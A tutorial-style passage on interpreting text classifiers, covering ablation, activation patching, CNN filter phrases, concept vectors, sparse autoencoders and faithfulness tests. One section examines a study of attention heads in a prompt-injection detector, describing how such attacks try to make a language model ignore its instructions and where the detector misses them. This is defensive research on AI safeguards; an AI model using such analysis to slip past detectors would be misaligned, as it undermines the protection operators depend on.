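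In the unhappy review, "negative" leads "positive" by 2.40 logits. "Did n't work" adds 3.84 to this lead and "a bad product" adds 2.00, while "work overall a" subtracts 3.24 and the bias subtracts 0.20. Without "a bad product" the lead is still 0.40, so "did n't work" is sufficient by itself. It is also necessary, since removing its contribution changes the lead to −1.44 and flips the label.

The phrases that count against the label stay active throughout. The earlier definition by Carter and colleagues instead requires a small set of inputs to produce the same label when everything else is missing. If "work overall a" were missing too, "a bad product" would be enough for a lead of 1.80. In the actual review that phrase isn't enough, because it has to outweigh the misplaced praise.

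A program finds a sufficient set by silencing the supporting phrases one at a time, starting with the weakest, until the label changes. Some predictions have no necessary phrase, which is the pattern that duplicate evidence produces. In the question "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient for the model to predict the answer type "number", but the model also predicted "number" without it.

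The method can also help identify the rule behind a word's score. A sentiment classifier trained on 2,250 sentences correctly labelled "Not frightening in the least and barely comprehensible" as negative, and "not" alone was sufficient for that label. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze then changed the ending to "very realistic". The label stayed negative, but "not" was now necessary, and removing it made the label positive. The classifier also labelled "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative. It apparently treats "not" as negative wherever it occurs, instead of as reversing the word that follows. The sufficient set had suggested this rule, and the edited sentences provided the evidence for it.

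### Switching parts off and swapping them

Silencing a phrase's filters is a form of ablation, which also works on attention heads, MLPs and whole layers. The result depends on what replaces the removed part. Kadem and Zheng distinguish *zero ablation*, which sets a head's output to zero, from *mean ablation*, which sets it to its average over many texts. A head may never output zero in normal operation, so later layers may react to it in unusual ways.

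Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Setting filter A to zero flips the label of the unhappy review. If A's average over all reviews were 3.0, mean ablation would reduce its value from 4.8 to 3.0, and the classifier would still label the review negative, with a probability of 72%. Zero ablation measures the effect of A's entire value, while mean ablation measures only the effect of how far that value is from its average.

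*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with its value from another text. For example, a researcher can run the classifier on "the film was good" and "the film was bad", copy a hidden state from the second run into the first, and check whether the label changes. This tests a particular difference between two texts, and the patched value is at least one that the network normally produces.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used patching to look for the layers where sentiment arises. GPT-2 is a text generator with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Hatua read the sentiment from its last layer with a linear probe, without fine-tuning the model. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had the most effect in layers 0 to 3. Negation, sarcasm and other effects of context did not peak in the middle layers (4 to 7), where Hatua had expected them to. Simple negation and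 sarcasm peaked in layer 11, and complicated double negations peaked in layer 1.

A patch that replaces a layer's whole hidden state also carries over everything the earlier layers computed. At the last layer, it gives the probe almost the same input as the other text would, so we should expect a large effect whatever the layer itself does. The effect therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 works out simple negation in its last layer. Measuring what a layer adds requires patching only the output of its heads or its MLP.

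Patching every connection between such parts takes a separate run for each. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the effects with gradients, much as gradient times input estimates the effect of a word. For each text, they made a copy with the sentiment words masked. They then multiplied the change in each part's output between the two texts by the gradient of the difference between the logits. The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to keep at least 90% of the model's performance, and most of their importance lay in a few layers. These were often not the layers that fine-tuning had changed most. Actually patching the selected connections did far more damage than patching the same number of random ones, which confirmed the estimates.

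The effects of several parts don't simply add up. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes interventions in layer 10 of a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. For a comment praising a horror-film podcast, changing unit 700 altered the predicted sentiment. Changing units 436 and 744 as well left the prediction unchanged, because those changes counteracted the change to unit 700. Such mismatches occurred in only about 1% of cases, but they show that testing one unit at a time can also overstate a unit's importance.

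### Attention heads in a prompt-injection detector

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined several of these methods to study a working classifier that detects prompt injections. These are texts that try to make a language model ignore its instructions or safety rules, and companies place detectors in front of their models to block them. The classifier is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, with 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) and 12 attention heads in each. Bouger and colleagues ran it on 30,000 prompts, a third of which were attacks. Four language models supplied the reference labels.

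For each prompt, they gave every head an *influence score*, which is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{influence} = \Delta \times C \times \alpha.$$

- $\Delta$ is the direction of the head's influence. It multiplies the head's output by the output layer's weights for "injection" minus those for "benign", so a positive value supports "injection".
- $C$ is the head's share of what its layer's attention adds to the hidden state.
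- $\alpha$ is the layer's share of what all the attention layers add.

If a head has $\Delta = 2$ and supplies 30% of its layer's output, and the layer has a share of 20%, the head's score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. The shares come from measuring how close a part's output is to the whole vector it helps form.

Since the final hidden state is a sum, $\Delta$ alone estimates how much a head adds directly to the difference between the logits. A head with a large output tends to have both a large $\Delta$ and a large $C$, so multiplying them to get the score counts the output's size twice. Unlike relevance scores, these scores therefore don't add up to the detector's output, and they are more useful for ranking heads.

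A few heads, mostly in layers 10 and 11, had the highest scores. Head 6 in layer 11 stood out, with an average positive score of 0.03 on attacks that the classifier caught and 0.13 on harmless prompts that it blocked by mistake. On harmless prompts that the classifier let through, the head's score was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the head doesn't simply detect injections.

Bouger and colleagues added up the scores layer by layer and found that the evidence for the two classes stayed fairly balanced through most of the network. When the detector made errors, the balance shifted near the end, with support for "injection" rising abruptly on harmless prompts that it blocked and support for "benign" rising on attacks that it missed. The heads active in errors resembled those active in correct predictions of the same label. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports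 something similar for a toxicity classifier that learns how much weight to give each layer, with errors resembling the predicted class more than the true one. This is not very surprising, because heads that push towards "injection" help make a detector answer "injection", whether or not that answer is correct.

The detector may also have more than one way of recognising a harmless prompt. The total scores for correctly accepted prompts formed three groups: 2,112 long, structured prompts, 11,377 ordinary instructions, and 6,942 very short tasks such as translations. These groups closely follow text length, so they may reflect the effect of length on the score as much as any difference in how the detector recognises harmless prompts.

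To test the ranking, Bouger and colleagues switched off six heads at a time. They chose the six that ranked highest on either correctly detected attacks or correctly accepted harmless prompts, using the full score, direction alone, or contribution alone. With all heads active, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.912.

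| Six heads that dominate on | Ranked by | Fall in F1 | Detected attacks lost | Accepted harmless prompts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Full score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detected attacks | Direction | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detected attacks | Contribution | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Accepted harmless prompts | Full score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Accepted harmless prompts | Direction | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
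| Accepted harmless prompts | Contribution | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

A negative number means that the detector accepted more harmless prompts than before. The largest effect was 273 fewer detected attacks, less than 3% of roughly 10,000. It came from ranking by direction alone, so the full score wasn't consistently the best guide. The full score also didn't find heads specific to harmless prompts. Switching off the six heads that dominated on those prompts made the detector miss 138 more attacks but accept only nine fewer harmless prompts.

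Bouger and colleagues suggest that the effects are small because the network is redundant, with other heads compensating for the missing ones. That is plausible, since six heads are only 4% of the detector's 144, and other researchers have removed many heads from transformers with little loss. But the effects would also be small if the score were highest for the wrong heads. The score leaves out the MLPs, which may contribute much to the decision, and what a head contributes by influencing later layers.

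A comparison with six randomly chosen heads, which the study lacks, would help to decide between these explanations. If switching off random heads did as much damage, the score would have little value as a ranking. If it did almost none, the score would at least identify heads that matter. Switching off larger groups could then test for redundancy, because a redundant network should suddenly get much worse once enough heads are gone.

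Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that they compare the outputs of early layers directly with the final direction between "injection" and "benign", although early layers may store information in another format. They suggest a tuned lens as a remedy. This limitation affects their main finding. An early head may detect an attack, and a head in layer 11 may then turn that signal into a push towards "injection". Only the later head would get a high score. Errors that seem to arise in the last layers could likewise have started in earlier ones. Patching could test this. One could take a harmless prompt that the detector blocks, reword it until the detector accepts it, and copy the output of single layers from the accepted version into the blocked one. If copying the output of an early layer were enough to correct the label, the error would have started there.

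## Naming the features inside one layer

Copying a hidden state from one text into another can show that a label depends on layer 10, but not which text pattern that layer responds to. Learning that requires finding the layer's learned features and naming each one. In a one-layer CNN, a person can do this by patiently reading lists of phrases. In a transformer, researchers usually train a second network to find the features and use a language model to name them, and both steps can go wrong.

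### The phrases behind a CNN filter

A filter's score for a phrase is the sum of its scores for the words. In a network trained on reviews of electronic products, Jacovi and colleagues found that one filter gave its highest score to "still working perfect":

$$\underbrace{1.58}_{\text{still}} + \underbrace{1.22}_{\text{working}} + \underbrace{3.62}_{\text{perfect}} = 6.42.$$

The next phrases on its list include "still working great" and "works as good", so the filter seems to detect praise for products that keep working.

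The scores of single words are a worse guide. Picking the highest-scoring word for each position separately gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.00 but isn't a phrase people write. Averaged over all filters, the highest-scoring phrase in real reviews scored 30% less than the best possible combination. Some high-scoring words are probably noise. "Crt", an old type of screen, scores 2.10 in the first position, more than "still". It rarely comes before other high-scoring words, so training did not lower its score.

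Phrases from real reviews include many accidental matches too, because max-pooling passes on each filter's best match, however poor. Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a cut-off value for each filter. They first assigned each filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight. They then ran the network on many texts, recording the filter's value and whether the predicted label matched the filter's class. The cut-off is the lowest value above which they matched at least 75% of the time.

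Setting every value below its filter's cut-off to zero discarded about 44% of the pooled phrases and slightly raised accuracy on film reviews. One filter lost 99.99% of its matches without any harm to the network. This is good evidence that weak matches can usually be left out of an explanation. They may still matter in some cases, since a few individual labels can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

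The remaining phrases often fall into several families. This table shows four phrases that pass the cut-off of a single filter, in a network trained on reviews of restaurants and other businesses:

| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was super intriguing" | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
| "also well worth" | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | 1 |
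| "go wrong pairing" | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | 2 |
| "go wrong when" | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |

A clustering program grouped the filter's phrases into families by their patterns of word scores. Phrases in the first family, which contains 83% of them, get most of their score from the last word. Phrases in the second get nearly all of theirs from "go wrong". In these reviews, "go wrong" almost always follows "can't" or "won't", although it looks like a complaint on its own. Someone who read only the top few phrases might have called the filter "strong praise" and missed the second family.

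Filters can also reject phrases. One filter scores "is extremely useful" at 9.50 and "is not useful" at 2.86, which is below its cut-off. "Useful" adds 3.96 to both scores, and "not" subtracts 3.40. The filter therefore handles this negation by lowering the total score, without reversing the contribution of "useful".

A good description of a filter includes its class, its cut-off, its families of phrases and the words that cancel them. This is longer than a one-word name, but a person can read it in a minute. Such a description is possible because each filter processes only a few words at a time.

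### Directions for concepts that people choose

Because of superposition, a learned feature in a transformer may be a direction spread over many hidden units. One way to find such a direction starts with collecting examples of a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this method, TCAV, and tested it on image classifiers.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a review classifier uses the concept of late delivery. They train a linear probe on the hidden states of one layer to tell reviews that mention late delivery from reviews that don't. The probe's weights form the *concept activation vector* $c$.

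The next step measures whether moving the hidden state towards the concept would raise the score of a class. It multiplies the gradient of the class's logit by $c$, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

$$S(x) = \nabla_h\, \text{logit}_{\text{negative}}(h)\cdot c.$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's texts for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100 negative reviews, the score is 0.9. The user can choose the concept after the classifier has been trained, and needs only examples of it.

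Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out several weaknesses in concept scoring. People may test only the concepts they already suspect. Ten concepts can all have high scores and still explain little of the model's behavior. The gradient can also miss concepts that matter only in combination. If a classifier responds when exactly one of two concepts is present, adding the first raises the score in some texts and lowers it in others, so neither concept stands out.

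### Concepts without labelled examples

Yeh and colleagues' own method, usually called ConceptSHAP, needs no examples of a concept. It searches for a small set of vectors that are enough to recover the classifier's decisions. For each hidden state, it calculates how strongly the state points along each vector and sets weak values to zero. A small network then has to rebuild the hidden state from these few numbers, and the rest of the classifier computes a label from the rebuilt state. The *completeness* of the set is

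$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. If guessing gives 50%, the classifier gets 90%, and the rebuilt states give 86%, the completeness is 36/40, or 0.9.

Training also pulls each vector towards the texts nearest to it and pushes the vectors apart, so that people can distinguish them too. To measure each concept's importance, the method divides the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, as in the earlier calculation but with concepts in place of words.

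A complete set can still contain concepts that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose angry reviews tend to be long and the hidden state records length, but the output layer gives length no weight. The small network could use length to predict the label and put the right sentiment into the rebuilt state, which would make length look like part of the explanation.

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, tried to prevent this with HI-Concept. During training, it switches off randomly chosen concepts and rewards vectors whose removal changes the predicted probabilities. It also rewards rebuilding the hidden state accurately, which makes it harder for the method to rely on just a few correlations. On a BERT classifier of film reviews, switching off one concept changed the share of recovered predictions by an average of 9.47 percentage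 points, compared with 0.06 for ConceptSHAP.

The difference is large, but HI-Concept trains for almost exactly what the test measures. The test also runs through the small rebuilding network, which is trained along with the concepts. Some of the effect may arise because that network learned to depend heavily on each concept, which the original classifier may not do.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

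A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labelled examples as well, but its dictionary usually has hundreds or thousands of them. It rewrites each hidden state in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the hidden state $h$ by one row of weights per feature and adds a bias, which gives each feature a number.
2. TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets all the others to zero. The numbers it keeps are the features' activations.
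3. The decoder has a direction for each feature, as long as the hidden state itself. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results and a bias.

In symbols,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the rebuilt state $\hat h$ match $h$. A common loss is

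$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state in the batch. A loss of 1 is therefore no better than always returning the average.

The two-unit layer that stored complaints, praise and mentions of price shows how an SAE can undo superposition. A review that contains only praise has the hidden state (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the encoder's rows are the three arrows, which a real SAE would have to learn in training. The encoder then computes about −0.5 for complaints, 1 for praise and −0.5 for price. With $K=1$, TopK keeps only the 1, and the decoder returns the arrow for praise, which is the original state. The SAE's second feature therefore has a clear meaning, which neither hidden unit had.

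The limit on active features matters more than the size of the dictionary. Without that limit, the network could rebuild any state from a mixture of hundreds of features, none of which would need to mean anything. Some SAEs penalize the total activation instead of using TopK, but according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this also shrinks the activations that survive. The loss often includes another term to revive *dead features*, which don't activate for any text.

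Anyone who trains an SAE on a classifier has to make several choices:

- **Texts.** General-purpose SAEs learn from huge collections of text. Le Bail and colleagues trained theirs only on the data for each classification task, between 12,000 and 120,000 texts. They used ten million training examples in all, so the SAE saw each hidden state about 83 times for the largest collection and over 800 times for the smallest.
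- **Layer.** Features near the output are closer to the decision, and features further back may be closer to the evidence. Yeh and colleagues suggest starting at the last layer and moving back until the concepts are specific enough to be useful.
- **Token.** For models that generate text, Le Bail and colleagues used the token just before the label, which serves the same purpose as BERT's extra token.
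- **Dictionary size and $K$.** They used twice as many features as the hidden state has coordinates, so 1,536 for BERT, and allowed ten to be active at once.

### From a feature to a name

The features come without names. To name one, a program collects texts that activate it strongly and texts that don't, then asks a language model what the first group has in common. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from several SAEs. One feature responded to "Eastern Roman Empire" and "Byzantium", as well as French and Spanish phrases for the same state, and was named "Byzantine Empire". Another, found in speeches from the US Congress, was named "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress".

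A second step tests the name on new texts. A language model, given only the name and the texts, predicts which texts activate the feature. Suppose 10 of 20 texts activate it. If the model picks nine of those ten and wrongly picks two of the others, it is right on 17 of the 20, or 85%. With a useless name, it would be right on about 50%.

The score depends heavily on which non-activating texts are included in the test. Le Bail and colleagues' feature "Cybersecurity-Spam" would probably score well under the name "technology" if all the other texts were about sport. Including news about new phones would show that the name is too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a name as well supported only if it still holds when tested on such closely related texts and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

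Automatic names are sometimes wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, meaning that a randomly chosen Italian example activated it more strongly than a randomly chosen other one about 99% of the time. But its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors", perhaps because its strongest examples were citations of Italian authors.

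A name can fit every text that activates a feature and still be too broad, because the feature may stay inactive on other texts that fit the name. Measuring this directly would require a complete list of texts that fit the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided the need for such a list in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that also activated the feature. They call this share the feature's *sensitivity*.

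Of 1,347 clearly named features tested in the language model Gemma 2, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts don't seem to be the cause. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

On these figures, only about 6% of clearly named features have this problem severely. But Tian and colleagues had first excluded nearly four-fifths of the features in their sample because they were too rare or stopped responding when the texts were shortened. The problem may be more common among the excluded features.

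### ClassifSAE: influential or coherent concepts

Training an SAE only to rebuild hidden states does not favor the features that matter for the label. Le Bail and colleagues made two changes to address this and called the result ClassifSAE.

The first change is a small linear classifier that trains together with the SAE. It receives only a chosen part of the dictionary's features and learns to reproduce the original model's predicted label. This pushes information about the label into that part, while the remaining features help to rebuild everything else. The second change is a penalty on features that are active too often. In each batch of 500 texts, a feature can be active on up to 50 (10%) without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the feature's activation on each additional text. This discourages the overactive, strongly correlated features found in a plain SAE.

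They compared ClassifSAE with a plain SAE, ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. They used seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, and four datasets: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Each method had to find 20 concepts, and three measurements show how good they were:

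- *Recovery accuracy* is the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when the state rebuilt from the concepts replaces the original hidden state.
- The *conditional flip rate* considers only texts in which a concept is active. It is the share of these whose label changes when the concept is switched off, averaged over the concepts.
- *ConceptSim* measures how similar in meaning the texts that activate a concept are, as the average cosine similarity between vectors that a separate network computes for them. In the table it is rescaled for each dataset, so that 0 means no more similar than any two texts and 1 means one standard deviation more similar.

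These are the averages over the four datasets for the smallest and the largest model:

| Model and method | Recovery accuracy | Conditional flip rate | ConceptSim | Texts activating a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | | |
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Plain SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
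| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |
| **Llama 8B** | | | | |
| ICA | 93.6% | 3.7% | 0.04 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 | 25% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61% |
| Plain SAE | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10% |

On BERT, HI-Concept's concepts have three times as much influence as ClassifSAE's, but the texts that activate each concept have much less in common. HI-Concept's concepts are each active in 39% of the texts on average, so some may be little more than the label itself. Switching off a concept that meant "this is a negative review" would flip many labels, but the concept wouldn't explain why the model chose them.

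HI-Concept also has the highest flip rate on five of the six other models. On the sixth, Llama, both SAEs have higher rates. The plain SAE's flip rate generally rises with model size. Le Bail and colleagues don't establish why, and size isn't the only difference between BERT and Llama. They fine-tuned BERT, but adapted Llama by learning a few vectors to put in front of each text, without changing its weights.

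The ranking on Llama also depends on counting only the texts in which a concept is active. Multiplying the flip rate in those texts by their share of all texts gives a rough overall flip rate, which is 4.5% for a HI-Concept concept and 1.8% for a ClassifSAE concept. Explaining a single prediction requires the rate for active texts, because it applies to concepts present in that text, while finding the main influences on the classifier's labels requires the overall rate.

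The plain SAE can have a low flip rate even when its concepts are relevant, because several of them can carry the same evidence. This happened on one news classifier, where Le Bail and colleagues switched off growing groups of concepts from the same topic. Switching off the plain SAE's concepts did less damage than switching off ClassifSAE's at first, but the difference disappeared once the whole group was off.

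ConceptSim gives higher scores to concepts whose texts share a subject. A feature that consistently detects negation or sarcasm could still score low, because its texts might be about phones, films or politicians. On Llama, ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher than ClassifSAE, so ClassifSAE's advantage in coherence doesn't hold for every model.

For news or product reviews, ClassifSAE seems the most useful of the five methods, because people can understand its concepts and the concepts still have some influence on the label. It also trains faster than HI-Concept, which has to run part of the original model at every step. On the news task, ClassifSAE took 2.5 minutes to train on BERT and 14 minutes on Llama, compared with 11 and 84 minutes for HI-Concept.

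### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, they should work well as inputs to a new classifier. Two studies from February 2025 tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ready-made SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a linear classifier on the result. On tasks such as detecting toxic comments and harmful prompts, this classifier usually did better than weighted word counts or a probe on the last token's hidden state. For toxicity detection in five languages, F1 scores were 0.85 to 0.90 with SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 with hidden states.

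Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, for tasks such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the hidden state, did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. An SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

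The choice of comparison accounts for part of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues' SAE features came from every token, while their hidden-state probe saw only the last one. If an insult comes early in a long comment, the last hidden state may retain little of it. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters:

| SAE probe | Best alternative | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
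|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest activation over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and all tokens | 8.7% |

The stronger alternative in the bottom row learns which tokens deserve attention. From the hidden states $x_t$ it computes

$$\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t\cdot q)\,(x_t\cdot v),$$

where training sets the vectors $q$ and $v$. With this probe available, more than half of the SAE's apparent wins disappeared.

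The comparison settles only part of the disagreement. The two studies used different tasks and feature selection methods, and Lamsiyah and colleagues say that only an experiment that matches these conditions could determine what causes the rest. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that using all the features preserves signals that a small selection loses, at least for toxicity in several languages. But in one of their comparisons across languages and layers, a selection of 10 to 50 features had a higher average score than the full set, although the full set had the highest individual scores.

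A big advantage for SAEs would have been surprising. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so they can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. They can only make the state's information easier to learn from, and a linear probe already learns easily from the raw state.

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but say these results concern the wrong kind of task. To use a probe, a researcher must know in advance what to look for, such as mentions of dogs. An SAE can help when the researcher doesn't know, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. It provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks.

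This argument sorts existing results, so it still needs new tests, but it suits someone explaining a classifier. The developer who saw "intellectual" push a harmless comment to 89% toxic had no reason to train a probe for that word's use in sarcastic insults. The developer might have gotten the idea from a list of active features, though an ordinary probe and some test sentences would probably be better for following it up.

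Researchers can also make discoveries with ordinary probes. In a collection of human and machine-written texts, one SAE feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The machine-written texts ended in a full stop more often. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw in the collection by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most. However, a probe gives one mixed pattern per label, while an SAE can list several patterns separately.

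In another case, a single SAE feature did outperform a probe on the hidden state. The feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. It was considerably more accurate than the probe on examples that a vote of three language models judged mislabelled, perhaps because a single feature was less able to learn the errors in the labels.

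Both studies built new classifiers from the hidden states of general language models. Neither study tried to explain the decisions of an existing classifier, so their results provide little evidence about whether SAE features are faithful explanations.

### Splitting, absorption and instability

An SAE's dictionary has no natural size, so where an SAE with 1,000 features has one for sport, an SAE with 10,000 may have separate ones for football, basketball and injuries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this *feature splitting* with features that recognise the first letter of a word. A probe uses the single best SAE feature for a letter, then the best two, and the letter counts as split if the second feature raises the F1 score by more than a set amount. In one SAE this happened for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in SAEs that allow fewer active features.

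Splitting makes features more specific, which can help, but it also means there is no correct count of the concepts a classifier uses. *Absorption* is worse because it makes a feature's name misleading. Tian and colleagues describe a "math" feature that stays inactive on algebra texts because an "algebra" feature is active instead.

Sparsity itself encourages this. Suppose a layer represents any complaint as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the complaint is about a battery, so that a complaint about a battery has the hidden state (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction would need two active features to rebuild that state. With $K=1$, training will prefer a different dictionary:

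| Text | Hidden state | "Complaint" feature, direction (1, 0) | "Battery complaint" feature, direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the screen | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint about the battery | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

One active feature is enough to reconstruct each state perfectly. But the feature that everyone would name "complaint" does not activate on complaints about batteries. Someone who switched it off to test whether complaints matter would find no effect on those reviews, and might conclude that the classifier treats them differently from other complaints.

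A bigger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't prove the information is absent. This affects everyday explanations because people tend to read a list of active features as a list of everything the model detected.

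A feature's gaps can also be hard to predict. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well one feature detected mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A company that checked a feature's name only on English reviews couldn't rely on it for French ones.

The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SAEs with different random starting points or settings produced substantially different features from the same model. Everyone who opens the same CNN finds the same filters, because they are part of the classifier. An SAE feature, however, belongs to a second network that approximates the classifier, and another equally good approximation may not contain it.

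Like Le Bail and colleagues, Stępień and colleagues use class labels to guide the features. While the SAE trains, they learn a table that assigns each feature to one or more classes. They suspect that the lack of such guidance causes some of the instability, but they didn't test that directly, and their experiments were on images.

Le Bail and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so their results don't show whether a different seed would produce the same 20 concepts. Checking would be quick, since ten runs on BERT, at two and a half minutes each, would take less than half an hour. A concept that appeared in only one run would be a poor basis for telling someone why the classifier rejected their text. Appearing in all ten would make it a better one, though its name could still be wrong.

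## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

Even a concept that turns up in every training run may have no influence on the label. Researchers therefore test explanations against the model itself. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed these tests and found that many of them can expose a false explanation but can't prove a true one. Passing several is still better evidence than passing one, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones:

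| Test | Applies to | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked words | Word scores | The probability changes no more than when random words go |
| Randomise the model's weights | Word scores | The same words stay at the top |
| Plant a shortcut in the training data | Word scores | The planted word isn't at the top |
| Train on random labels | Word scores | The top-ranked words cluster in certain positions |
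| Predict labels on new texts | Any explanation | Predictions are no better than without the explanation |
| Change the feature inside the model | Learned features | The prediction moves no more than after a random change of the same size |
| Repeat the analysis on a random model | Learned features | The random model's features look just as good |

### Removing the words that an explanation picks

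DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most common measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the picked words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a low value is good, even though the name suggests the opposite.

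Suppose a classifier gives "The screen is bright but the battery died" a 90% probability of being negative. With invented probabilities, three explanations of two words each might score as follows:

| Words picked | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "battery", "died" | 35% | 0.55 | 85% | 0.05 |
| "screen", "bright" | 94% | −0.04 | 12% | 0.78 |
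| "is", "but" (chosen at random) | 87% | 0.03 | 50% | 0.40 |

"Battery" and "died" do well on both measures. "Screen" and "bright" fail because removing them makes the classifier more confident in "negative", so they can't be why it chose that label.

The two measures can also disagree. If the review went on to say that the charger broke, deleting "battery" and "died" might lower the probability only to 88%, even though those two words alone would still give 85%. Low comprehensiveness with good sufficiency usually means that the text contains other evidence for the same prediction, not that the explanation is false.

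Many methods score every word instead of picking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They also scored words at random for comparison. These are the results for film reviews, with a classifier that puts an LSTM on top of BERT:

| Word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with words that people marked (0 to 1) |
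|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Gradients | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Attention matched human highlights best, but removing its top words hurt the model's predictions less than removing LIME's. Comparing explanations with human highlights would have led to the wrong choice of method here, because it measures plausibility, not whether an explanation is true of the model.

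The comparison with random scores matters because removing any words does some harm. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.58 and random scores had 0.49. Lower is better, so the words that attention ranked highest were worse than random ones at recovering the prediction.

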